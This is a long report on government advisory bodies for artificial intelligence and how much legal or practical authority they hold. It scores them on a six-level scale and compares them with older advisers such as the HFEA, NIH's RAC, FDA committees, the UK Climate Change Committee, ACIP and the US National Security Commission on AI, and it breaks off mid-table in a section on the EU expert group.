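# When advisory AI bodies gained real authority and when they stayed symbolic

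## What advisory AI bodies are and how to measure their authority

An advisory AI body is a council, board, commission or institute whose main task is to inform a government's decisions about artificial intelligence. Ministers, legislators or regulators make the decisions. Governments have founded many such bodies since 2018. A few later gained legal powers, large budgets or a fixed place in official procedure. Most remained advisory, and governments closed several of them. It is hard to say what evidence would justify calling the weaker ones symbolic.

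### Three kinds of body

The most common kind is the national council. A minister or head of government picks the members, mostly academics, company founders, lawyers and industry staff, who keep their existing jobs. They meet a few times a year and write reports, and a ministry usually supplies the secretariat. Britain's former AI Council fitted this pattern. The UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* defined it as a "non-statutory expert committee of independent members", meaning that no act of parliament established it.

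An AI body's name is a poor guide to its role. Malta announced an AI Governance Council in July 2026, but according to the Office of the Principal Permanent Secretary's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Governance Council* (2026), the government's Chief AI Officer chairs it and its job is to provide central oversight of the state's AI projects. It is closer to a steering committee inside the civil service than to a group of outside advisers.

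An expert board or commission has a narrower task. A commission typically reports on a set question and then dissolves, while a board reviews one field continuously. One such board is the Responsible AI Advisory Panel at Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds online services for the state. The panel's second meeting, in June 2026, included a long discussion of how departments tell the public about the AI tools they use (GDS, 2026). Some boards have a legal basis, including the European Union's scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to an investigation.

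Safety institutes differ from both because they have full-time employees. Their technical staff test advanced AI models, study the risks and publish methods and results. The British institute, UK AISI, is a well-known example. An institute normally sits inside a ministry, which hires its staff and pays for its computers, so its director answers to a minister much as other senior officials do.

### The right to decide and control over decisions

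*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. For example, a minister may hold every legal power over a decision but sign whatever the experts recommend, which leaves real authority with the experts.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. Neither knows at first what each project would bring, but both can put effort into finding out. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior learns the facts, she picks her own favourite and can ignore the subordinate. If only he learns them, she accepts his proposal, because some of the alternatives would do real damage and she cannot tell which. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − E)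 × e. Suppose a minister's own officials understand an AI question with probability 0.2 and a council understands it with probability 0.9. The council then prevails 72% of the time, even though it has no legal power. If the ministry hires specialists and E rises to 0.6, the figure drops to 36%.

The superior accepts the proposal only because the two sides' aims overlap to some degree. Aghion and Tirole write her expected payoff as

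E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (her cost of learning)

Here B is her gain from the project she likes best, and α, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of B she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. The subordinate has a matching formula, in which he gains (1 − E)·b per unit increase in e, before subtracting the effort of investigating, where b is his benefit from his own favourite. So the more the superior learns by herself, the less reason he has to investigate. Giving him formal authority strengthens his incentive because she can no longer overrule him, but it also means she loses control.

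Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority while the superior keeps formal authority. Two are overload and urgency, which leave the superior little time to check the subordinate's work. Dividing power among several superiors has a similar effect.

Governments are more complicated than Aghion and Tirole's model. A minister hears from civil servants, party colleagues and companies as well as from a council, so a minister who learns nothing from the council may still be well informed. Because trust and patronage also matter, this report uses *de facto authority* for all influence that rests on expertise, trust or a powerful patron without a legal right, which is somewhat wider than Aghion and Tirole's concept.

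### Six levels

Formal authority is the easier of the two to measure, because a legal text defines it. The scale below runs from 0 to 5, and a body's level is the highest one whose test it passes.

| Level | Test | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The body has closed, has no members in office, or has stopped meeting and publishing | A long gap between reports while members still meet |
| 1 | The body gives advice, and the government may ignore it in silence | A launch announcement with no meeting after it |
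| 2 | A law or decree obliges the government to consult the body or to answer its advice | A minister's habit of asking |
| 3 | The body can legally demand information, or access to AI models | Access that a company grants by agreement and can withdraw |
| 4 | A finding by the body can legally start action by another authority | A letter of the kind that any citizen could send to a regulator |
| 5 | The body itself can approve, set conditions or block | Advice that others happen to follow every time |

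A body can have a higher level of authority without having every level below it. For example, legislators could let a board trigger an investigation (level 4) without giving it the right to demand documents (level 3), and the board would then depend on whatever others chose to show it. The record should note any level missing below the body's highest one.

The number should be reported alongside the body's legal basis and whether it has its own budget and staff. Legal basis matters because a minister can abolish a body that a minister created by signature, while abolishing a statutory body takes a vote of the legislature. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, money and staff largely determine e, the adviser's chance of knowing something the minister does not.

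### A worked example: Ireland's AI Advisory Council

Ireland's AI Advisory Council first met in January 2024. Dara Calleary, then the junior minister for digital affairs, created it and appointed its 14 members after an open call. The Department of Enterprise's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government* describes them as volunteers who speak for themselves, not their employers, meet at least three times a year, and advise individual ministers and a Cabinet committee on the economy. Calleary called the Council an "agile sounding board". After changes in November 2024 it had 15 members. The department's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* lists them, including professors, founders of start-ups, a former trade union official, a lawyer at OpenAI and a policy head at Amazon Web Services.

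According to the Government of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council*, the Council had three tasks: answering requests from the government, setting its own work plan of further advice, and speaking to the public about AI. Setting its own work plan gave it more freedom than a body that may only reply to questions. Its five published papers cover facial recognition by the police, the creative industries, education, Ireland's general AI policy, and AI-generated intimate images.

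None of this passes the test for level 2, so the Council scores 1. When it delivered the paper on intimate images in January 2026, the responsible minister, Niamh Smyth, promised to "carefully consider" the recommendations (Department of Enterprise, *Minister Smyth welcomes advice from AI Advisory Council*). That promise was a courtesy that a later minister could drop. The Council's three tasks include no right to demand documents or models, and no regulator had to act on its findings.

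The body's legal basis and resources were just as modest. It rested on a ministerial decision, and the department supplied its secretariat. The Department of Enterprise's *Call for expressions of interest* offered members no pay, only a refund of travel and subsistence costs, for an expected 5 to 15 days of work a year. Fifteen members would therefore supply 75 to 225 days a year in total, at most roughly the working year of one full-time official.

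In December 2025 the Irish parliament's Joint Committee on AI recommended that the government make the Council permanent, fund it and make it broadly representative of society, according to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*. Broad representation would have changed the Council's character, since the department had designed it for expert advice and had ruled out a representative forum. Permanence and funding would have improved its chances of survival and the quality of its work, but it would have stayed at level 1 because ministers could still ignore it.

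### What would raise the score

Moving to level 2 requires a duty on the government, and the laws governing two older Irish bodies come close to imposing one. The National Economic and Social Council advises on economic and social strategy. Under the terms of reference in its *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), its reports must be submitted to the government, laid before both houses of parliament, and published. This makes the advice hard to suppress, but no minister has to reply to it. The Climate Change Advisory Council has a stronger position because it has a set role in a recurring decision. Its tasks include proposing carbon budgets to the minister, according to the Government of Ireland's *Government appoints a new Chair and re-appoints 3 current members*. For the AI Council, an act could oblige the minister to seek its opinion before adopting a national AI strategy,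 and to publish within a fixed period a reply that accepts each recommendation or explains the refusal. Either duty alone would be enough for level 2.

For level 3, legislators would have to give the Council power to demand documents or model access from companies, with a penalty for refusal. Ireland gave such powers to other bodies in 2026. The parliamentary researchers Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* that the bill gives supervision and enforcement powers to market surveillance authorities, the sectoral regulators that enforce the EU's AI Act, subject to independent adjudication and the courts. Extending such powers to the Council as it stood would have entitled members employed by OpenAI and Amazon to read their competitors' confidential files. A level 3 council therefore needs conflict-of-interest rules and probably a paid staff to handle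 the material.

The Council could reach level 4 through the same regulators. An amendment could require a market surveillance authority that receives a formal finding from the Council to open an examination or give written reasons for declining within a set time. The Council still could not fine anyone or withdraw a product, but it could force a decision that the regulator might have preferred to avoid.

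### Its status in December 2026

The government had set up the Council for an initial two years, which ended in January 2026. In August the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, named the board of the new AI Office of Ireland and, in the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026), welcomed two professors to it as "former members" of the Council. The Law Society Gazette's *Mary Doyle first chair of Ireland's AI Office* (2026) described them the same way. Burke did not say whether the Council had closed or the two had merely left it. The Department of the Taoiseach's *Government publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026) includes plans for a new AI Advisory Unit for the public service, and in October the Taoiseach, Ireland's head of government, was planning to chair a Cabinet committee on AI, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach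 to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). Neither plan shows whether the Council still exists. It is therefore safest to rate the Council at level 1 until January 2026 and treat its level since then as unconfirmed, with level 0 a real possibility.

An act signed on 21 July 2026 gives the AI Office the formal authority the Council lacked, making it an independent statutory body that coordinates enforcement of the EU's AI Act in Ireland. The two professors gained a share in that authority by moving to the Office, but the Council's own powers did not change.

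### Power without effect, and effect without power

The paper on intimate images shows how much a level 1 body can sometimes achieve. It followed the discovery that users of Grok, the AI app on the social network X, could remove clothing from pictures of real people, including children. The Council judged Irish law strong enough but found a gap in the EU's AI Act. It wanted Ireland to use its EU presidency in the second half of 2026 to press for a ban under Article 5, the act's list of prohibited practices, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland told to use EU presidency*. The leaders of the governing coalition agreed at a meeting on 19 January. The Irish Times' *State's EU presidency to include work on disabling non-consensual images* (2026) says they accepted the "key recommendations", while the Irish Examiner's *Grok scandal* says they accepted all the recommendations. The circumstances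 resemble those in which Aghion and Tirole expect a subordinate to prevail, because the matter was urgent, the law was technical, and ministers and advisers wanted much the same thing.

The ban is weaker evidence of the Council's influence. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on it in early May, before Ireland's presidency began, as part of a wider package of changes to the AI Act, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Companies had to comply by 2 December 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act*, a law firm's briefing. Irish ministers may have argued for the ban during the spring, but the dates do not show that the Council's advice produced it. The advice did, however, become the government's stated position within days.

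At the other end of the scale, a level 5 body may never use its power. If it can block an AI model but has nobody able to examine one, it will tend to accept the developer's own account of the model, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. But an unused veto can also be effective, if developers correct their models beforehand because they expect a refusal. Counting vetoes cannot separate the two cases, but examining drafts, correspondence and changes to release plans might.

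For the same reason, a low score does not make a body symbolic. Calling it symbolic requires evidence that it had no effect: ministers had already decided before the advice arrived, its recommendations changed no text, budget or date, or requests for its advice stopped. Ireland's Council does not fit that description on its intimate images paper. Its other four papers would each need the same check before anyone could call the Council as a whole symbolic.

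## What older advisory bodies show about gaining and losing power

AI councils are too young to show how an adviser's authority changes over decades, but older bodies in medicine, biology and climate policy have longer records. Political scientists have also developed four explanations of when experts and agencies gain or lose power, based respectively on the government's reasons for wanting advice, the body's reputation, the bargain at its founding, and the next change of government.

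### Four explanations and what each predicts

Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, starts from the needs of the organisation that receives the advice. It may use knowledge instrumentally, to do its job better. It may consult experts to look competent and strengthen its claim to a policy field, which she calls legitimising use. Or it may cite experts to support a position it already holds, which she calls substantiating use.

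How an organisation uses expertise depends partly on how others judge it. An organisation judged by its results has a reason to find out what works, while one judged by its statements and decisions may only need to display expertise. Substantiating use is most likely where people disagree about a policy but agree that scientific evidence should settle the dispute. If this holds for AI, a ministry with no measurable results to answer for will publicise its council widely but use little of its work.

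The three uses often occur under similar conditions, so Boswell lists signs that distinguish them. When an organisation uses research instrumentally, the topics follow its own targets, senior officials read the findings closely, and nobody has much interest in publicity. An organisation seeking legitimacy publicises its research widely but keeps its researchers at some distance from decisions. One that wants support for a position publicises selected findings. Boswell applied the framework to the European Commission's immigration directorate because symbolic use was especially likely there, so the case can illustrate symbolic use but cannot show how common symbolic use is.

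In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter studied American executive agencies between 1862 and 1928 and looked for the source of their power inside the agencies. Mid-level bureau chiefs won new programmes such as the parcel post, often despite indifference or opposition in Congress, according to the summary in Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012). They did so by earning the trust of farmers, academics and businesses, groups with little else in common. Carpenter and Krause's *Reputation and Public Administration* (2012) defines reputation as the beliefs that many different audiences hold about an organisation's abilities, aims and past. If Carpenter is right, an adviser gains authority slowly, as its record becomes visible, and politicians who overrule a trusted adviser lose standing with its audiences.

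Writing in 1989, Terry Moe expected an agency's first design to last longer and matter more than later changes. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) summarises his argument that the politicians who create an agency know they will lose office one day, so they try to protect it from their successors. Their opponents look for chances to impose rules that "inhibit the agency's performance" (Moe, quoted in adambrown.info's reading notes on *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*). A body may therefore be weak because somebody wanted it to be.

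That expectation holds only if agencies survive, and Lewis tested whether they do. He followed 426 US agencies created after 1945 and found that 251 of them, or 59%, had ended by the close of 1997. (The article itself prints 62%.) He then estimated how various factors changed the hazard rate, which is an agency's chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted that long. In his model each factor multiplies the hazard by e^β, where β is the estimated coefficient:

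- a president from a different party than the founding president: β = 0.52, so the hazard is about 1.68 times as high
- creation by statute and not by executive action: β = −0.73, so the hazard is about 0.48 times as high

Multiplying the two gives 0.81, so a statutory agency under a president of the other party faced a slightly lower risk than an agency created by executive action whose founding party still held the White House. However, Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, which are usually smaller and easier to close.

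*The Politics of Agency Death*, a study of UK executive agencies from 1989 to 2012, similarly found that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with heavy media coverage. An agency's performance against its targets made no difference to its risk of being ended. Good work alone may therefore not be enough for an agency to survive, although meeting targets is narrower than having a reputation in Carpenter's sense.

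### Embryo research: from a report to a licensing authority

Doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation in 1978, when Britain had no law on research with human embryos. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose a policy. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research. Research would have to stop 14 days after fertilisation, and using an embryo without permission would be a crime. Three of the 16 members opposed embryo research altogether.

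The report had no legal force, and opponents of embryo research acted first. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have ended such research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. That year the Medical Research Council, a public funder, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which visited clinics, checked research proposals against the 14-day limit and issued licences. The licences had no legal effect, but a scientist who ignored the authority risked losing grants and the respect of colleagues. In 1989 it changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority, which showed that it expected a law to replace it.

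Parliament passed that law in 1990. Ministers had offered a choice between a clause banning embryo research and one permitting it under licence, and the Commons chose licensing by 364 to 193 in a free vote. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began issuing licences in 1991. In seven years, oversight of embryo research had moved from a level 1 committee to a level 5 regulator on the six-level scale.

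Carpenter's account fits the years between the report and the act, since inspectors had already been applying the 14-day limit in laboratories for five years when MPs voted. The choice of a statute fits Moe's account. Supporters of research had seen how close a ban had come, and they had good reason to want an authority that a later minister could not close by letter. The statute may have helped in 2010, when a new coalition government planned to abolish the authority and divide its work among other regulators. The government gave up the plan in 2013.

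UK AISI resembles the Voluntary Licensing Authority in that developers agree to let it test their models. A proposed British AI regulator would correspond to the authority created in 1990. But the embryologists had much less freedom than AI companies have. They worked in a limited number of clinics in one country, many needed public grants, and they risked a ban if self-regulation failed. An AI company can raise private money and move its work abroad. The 14-day limit was also unusually easy to apply, since an inspector only had to count the days. No comparable number marks when an AI model becomes too dangerous to release.

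### Recombinant DNA: review as a condition of funding

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974. Leading biologists had just called for a pause in some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. In 1976 NIH published safety guidelines that sorted such experiments by risk. The riskiest needed the committee's review and the NIH director's approval.

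No statute gave the RAC this role. Its power over researchers came from NIH funding. An institution that accepted NIH funds for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines in all its research of that kind or risk losing the funds. NIH did withdraw grants from Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried a gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without the required permission at home. Companies without NIH money could follow the guidelines voluntarily.

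The committee's influence peaked with gene therapy. It debated each proposed trial in public before the NIH director decided, and in 1990 it endorsed the first approved attempt to treat a disease by inserting a gene into a patient's cells. Formally this was level 2, because the director had to wait for the committee's opinion but could reject it. But a negative vote was very hard for a university researcher to get around.

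The National Institutes of Health (NIH) took away its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's power over gene therapy trials in stages. In 1996 NIH director Harold Varmus proposed abolishing the committee. He kept it after objections, but in 1997 NIH ended the requirement that it approve trials and left approval to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already reviewed them. From 2016 the committee reviewed only exceptional cases. In 2019 NIH ended its review of individual trials and turned the committee into a panel on new technologies.

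A scandal in the middle of this decline did not reverse it. Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. Inquiries then showed that researchers using the same type of virus had reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to NIH as promptly as the guidelines required. NIH tightened its reporting rules, but the committee did not regain its power over approvals. The episode also shows that a funding condition can work poorly when the funder does not check compliance.

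Boswell's instrumental use fits the RAC better than Lewis's explanation does. NIH cut the committee's role under Democratic presidents in 1997 and 2016 and under a Republican in 2019, which does not fit Lewis's explanation well. NIH needed the RAC while the hazards were unknown and few officials understood them, but needed it less as experience accumulated and the FDA hired its own reviewers. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior had become more likely to know the answer, so the adviser had less influence. Moe's account explains why the cuts were so easy. No coalition in Congress had written the committee into law, so NIH could shrink it by amending its own guidelines.

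Private companies pay for the most advanced AI models, so conditions on government grants would reach few of them. A government could still require outside review before it buys an AI system or provides public computing time, but companies that wanted neither government sales nor public computing time could refuse. The feared accidents with ordinary recombinant DNA experiments did not happen, which made less review reasonable. AI is different because each new generation of models can do things that reviewers have not yet examined.

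### Drug committees: frequent agreement, uncertain influence

The FDA decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States. It can first ask an advisory committee of outside experts to review the evidence. The committee discusses the product in public and usually votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote. The committees' long record gives researchers a rare chance to compare what advisers recommended with what the government did across many cases.

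*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that the FDA's final action matched the committee's recommendation in 78% of cases. The study covered 376 advisory committee meetings from 2008 through 2015: 271 on first approvals, 78 on new uses for existing products and 27 on safety measures. The FDA held 759 such meetings in those years, 404 of which included votes, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*.

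When the FDA disagreed with an advisory committee, it was more restrictive than a committee that had voted in favour in three quarters of cases, and less restrictive than one that had voted against in the rest. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided and when the question concerned safety. It was not associated with media coverage, statements by members of the public or committee members' conflicts of interest.

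A later study seems to contradict the direction of these disagreements. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA had acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. When it departed from a vote on a new drug, it had usually approved a drug that the committee opposed. The difference comes largely from when the researchers looked:

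| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within one year | Approved by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Against | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

The later totals are smaller because they leave out eight votes that a second vote replaced. After one year, 22 drugs with a favourable vote lacked approval and eight with an unfavourable vote had it. The FDA was the more cautious side in 22 of these 30 disagreements, or 73%, close to the 75% that Zhang and colleagues found. By late 2022, most of the drugs still waiting after a favourable vote had won approval, and so had more of those that committees had opposed. Many of these later approvals may have rested on new evidence, so they did not all amount to overruling the committee. But the FDA seldom reconvened the committee to review that evidence.

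High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not prove that the committees have influence. Daval and colleagues offer several possible reasons for it: the experts may persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict what it would have done anyway, or the FDA may arrange the committee to favour a decision it has already made. The last possibility is worth checking because temporary members cast about half the votes. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* examined 88 meetings and found that the FDA's action matched the recommendation of temporary members in 87.5% of cases and that of permanent members in 80.7%. This gap could easily be due to chance, so the data give little support to the idea that the FDA packs its committees.

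The FDA has more control over whether to consult its committees at all. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed over half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and only 6% in 2021. This decline happened even though a statute has required the FDA since 2007 to send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not. A count of accepted recommendations would not show the decline, because an agency can agree with its advisers nearly every time and still depend on them less each year.

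Boswell's explanation fits much of this record. The FDA publicly cited supportive votes when it authorised a COVID-19 vaccine for children and when it moved to withdraw the drug Makena, which looks like substantiating use. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets the results of Daval and colleagues as a sign that the FDA uses committees to gain legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. That is plausible, but voting records cannot show motives, and cost or the pandemic may also have reduced the number of meetings. Carpenter's account explains the reaction to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved after a nearly unanimous negative vote. The FDA drew heavy public criticism for the approval, which would hardly have happened if the committee had been unknown.

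The FDA's advisory committees matter because they advise an agency that decides whether a company can sell a new drug. To get approval, the company must give the FDA its trial data. An AI council that copied the committees' public meetings and votes, but had no regulator like the FDA to advise, would have neither the data nor a decision to influence.

### The Climate Change Committee and the duty to respond

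The Climate Change Act 2008 created Britain's Climate Change Committee and obliges the government to respond to it. The minister must obtain the committee's advice before proposing a carbon budget to Parliament. Each budget caps the country's emissions over a five-year period, and the minister must publish reasons if the proposed level differs from the committee's. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year, and the government must lay a response before Parliament by 15 October.

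Small differences in wording can make a government's duty to respond to an advisory body much stronger or weaker. A strong duty names the person who must reply and sets a deadline. It requires reasons for each recommendation the government rejects, because a general reply can skip the awkward ones. The reply also has to reach someone who can use it, such as a parliamentary committee, a court or the press. The FDA's duty to explain why it did not consult a committee is weak on this last point, because the explanation goes into a letter about one drug, and few people outside the company have a reason to read it.

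A duty to publish reasons for rejecting advice makes rejection harder. A minister who could otherwise ignore the advice in silence, without knowing the subject, must find reasons that will survive expert criticism, which takes time and staff. This makes Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior even more likely to accept a proposal, because accepting remains easy, especially when the consequences fall years later.

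The British Parliament set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level the Climate Change Committee had recommended, but governments were much slower to adopt the policies needed to stay within them. In its 2024 progress report, the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emission cuts required for the 2030 target. Ministers had answered the committee every year and had seldom disputed its goals. Even when a government has a duty to respond to advice, accepting a recommendation does not commit it to fund the work or act by a set date unless the law requires that too.

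Courts can enforce such duties, but they mostly enforce procedure. In 2022 the High Court in London found the government's net zero strategy unlawful, partly because the minister had given Parliament too little detail on how the policies would meet the carbon budgets. The court ordered a better report and left the choice of policies to the government. The ruling concerned the minister's own duty to report under the Climate Change Act, but a court would probably treat a failure to reply to the Climate Change Committee similarly.

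Moe's explanation fits this body best. The act passed with support from all the main parties, so few legislators had a reason to make the committee weak. Its supporters chose a statute because they wanted future governments to keep costly promises. The statute has not fully protected the committee. After its chair left in 2023, the committee worked for about two years without a permanent successor. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative opposition leader, promised to repeal the act. Repeal is the danger Lewis describes, although her party had voted for the act in 2008.

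Climate advisers have an advantage that AI advisers lack, because everyone measures emissions in the same unit and the committee can show in one number how far a government has fallen behind. Carbon budgets also run for five years, which leaves time for an annual report and reply. AI companies release new models every few months, so if a government has until October to answer advice from June, its reply could concern a model that people no longer use. An AI council would need deadlines of weeks for urgent findings. The duty to reply would also bind only the government, while companies make most decisions about AI models.

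### ACIP: legal power without secure seats

The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) had more formal authority than any other adviser described here, but within a year it had lost the ability to use it. Founded in 1964, the committee recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the recommendations the CDC adopts affect insurance coverage. Since 1993 it has also decided which vaccines the Vaccines for Children programme covers, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* explains that the committee's recommendations help determine which vaccines poorer children receive free and which private insurers must cover without charging the patient. The committee's authority over the children's programme is level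 5.

The law gave the committee these powers but left the choice of members to the health secretary. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-time critic of vaccines who had become secretary that year, removed all 17 members and appointed others. The new committee stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns and left the decision to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative for the virus. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11.

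The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving, set aside votes by the new committee and blocked the January cuts. Murphy relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires the government's advisory panels to be balanced, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*. The government appealed only the order on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October one appeals judge complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees.

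ACIP has not met since the March order, because it lacks enough members to act and the government fears that a court would block new ones too. Decisions that depend on it have stopped. *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that the FDA recently approved a new flu vaccine that did well in tests on older adults, but that the CDC has issued no recommendation on its use. In June the health department gave the committee a new charter that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines. In August President Trump signed an order calling for doctors to spread childhood vaccinations over separate visits, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). The department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026. The committee now stands at 0 on the six-level scale, although the laws that once put it at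 5 remain in force.

This is close to what Lewis's findings would suggest, since the attack followed a change of government. But Lewis counted agencies that presidents and legislators ended, and Kennedy kept this one, with good reason. Opponents lose nothing by closing a committee that has no legal power, but a committee whose votes decide what insurers pay for is worth taking over. Legal powers therefore make appointments matter more, and a statute that grants those powers without protecting members' terms leaves the body open to takeover. The rewritten charter fits Moe's account, in which opponents change an agency's structure once they control it.

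The committee's reputation did not protect its members, but it affected how medical groups responded. Groups that had relied on its advice for decades sued, and several professional societies now publish their own vaccine recommendations. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this a "Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace a working committee. IDSA Reporter, which quotes him, belongs to one of the groups that sued.

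Few AI bodies could count on defenders like the paediatricians, who are organised and well funded and could point to patients whom the changes affected. The people who rely on an AI council's advice are harder to identify, and most councils have no power whose loss would give anyone a clear reason to sue. ACIP also had a more settled method than AI advisers do, since it judged products that the FDA had already licensed after clinical trials. A minister who replaced an AI council's members could therefore more easily present the change as an ordinary disagreement among experts.

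## How advice is adopted when the adviser has no power

Most AI advisers are at level 1, where governments are free to ignore them, yet some of their advice becomes law. This requires someone to turn a recommendation into legal text and a legislator to put that text into a bill that passes. Advisers differ widely in how much of this work they do themselves.

### The US National Security Commission on AI

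Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the annual defence act that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The act asked the commission to review AI in national security and report to Congress and the administration within six months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018). Congress later allowed more time, and the commission worked until October 2021.

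The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had 15 members. Leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of them, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. According to NSCAI's published list of commissioners, Mac Thornberry, then chair of the House Armed Services Committee, nominated the commission's chair, former Google head Eric Schmidt. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, nominated the vice chair, former deputy defence secretary Robert Work. These two committees write the defence act every year, so the commission was advising the people who had picked its leaders.

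Congress has passed a defence act every year for six decades, and a proposal included in it does not need its own majority. Trump vetoed the 2021 act in December 2020 over matters that had little to do with AI, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021.

NSCAI fitted its work to this calendar. It issued recommendations in batches while legislators were still drafting, including 35 that the commissioners approved unanimously in one sitting, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. NSCAI's *Staff List* shows two people in legislative affairs. The final report of March 2021 included an appendix of draft legislation. The commissioners then planned to spend six months trying to get specific proposals into the next defence act, according to their executive director, Yll Bajraktari, in Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping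 Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the same 2018 act created to study cyberattacks, worked in a similar way. It made 82 recommendations, and its staff followed them with 54 draft laws in *Legislative Proposals* (2020). A senator and a representative led the commission, so it had its own votes in both chambers. A 2025 memo on the commission's lessons, published by the think tank FDD, recommends writing draft legislation and hiring staff who have worked in Congress. FDD houses the commission's successor project, so this is the view of insiders, but the reasoning is sound because a busy legislator can accept finished text much more easily than a general aim.

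The 2021 defence act included 19 of NSCAI's recommendations, according to Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. This is the best available count of the commission's success, but Rigler gave no list and no total for comparison. The figure covers only that act, which Congress passed two months before the final report appeared, so it cannot measure what happened to that report.

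It is also unclear how much of a recommendation had to be adopted for Rigler to count it. NSCAI had proposed a steering committee on emerging technology that intelligence leaders would help run. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the AI provisions, the act permits the defence secretary to set one up but does not require it. That could count as full or partial adoption.

Most of the adopted items Rigler mentioned were modest, such as testing recruits for computational thinking and training personnel departments to develop AI talent, though they also included money for civilian research. The final report's more ambitious ideas were harder to get adopted. For example, it proposed academies to train digital specialists for government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), but the next defence act did not create one.

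The next defense authorization act did require reports on NSCAI's recommendations to the Defense Department, covering any resulting activities and the funding for each, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*. This was close to a duty to respond, although the commission had closed almost three months before the act became law. Anyone who wanted a better count than Rigler's could start from those reports.

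### The EU expert group and the AI Act

In June 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 members from companies, universities and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. The guidelines, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The recommendations followed in June and favoured risk-based governance, with a survey of the EU laws that already applied, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*.

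Unlike NSCAI, the group wrote no draft law and had no legislators to lobby at first, because in the EU only the Commission can propose legislation. The Commission's incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised AI legislation in July 2019. The Commission published a discussion paper in February 2020 and a bill in April 2021, which became law as the AI Act in 2024.

The link between guidelines and law is unusually well documented. In the memorandum that accompanied its bill, the Commission wrote that the minimum requirements for high-risk AI systems derived from the group's guidelines. Recital 27 of the final act, part of its explanatory preamble, lists all seven requirements by name but calls them non-binding. How much of each became a legal duty varies:

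| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest provision in the AI Act |
|---|---|
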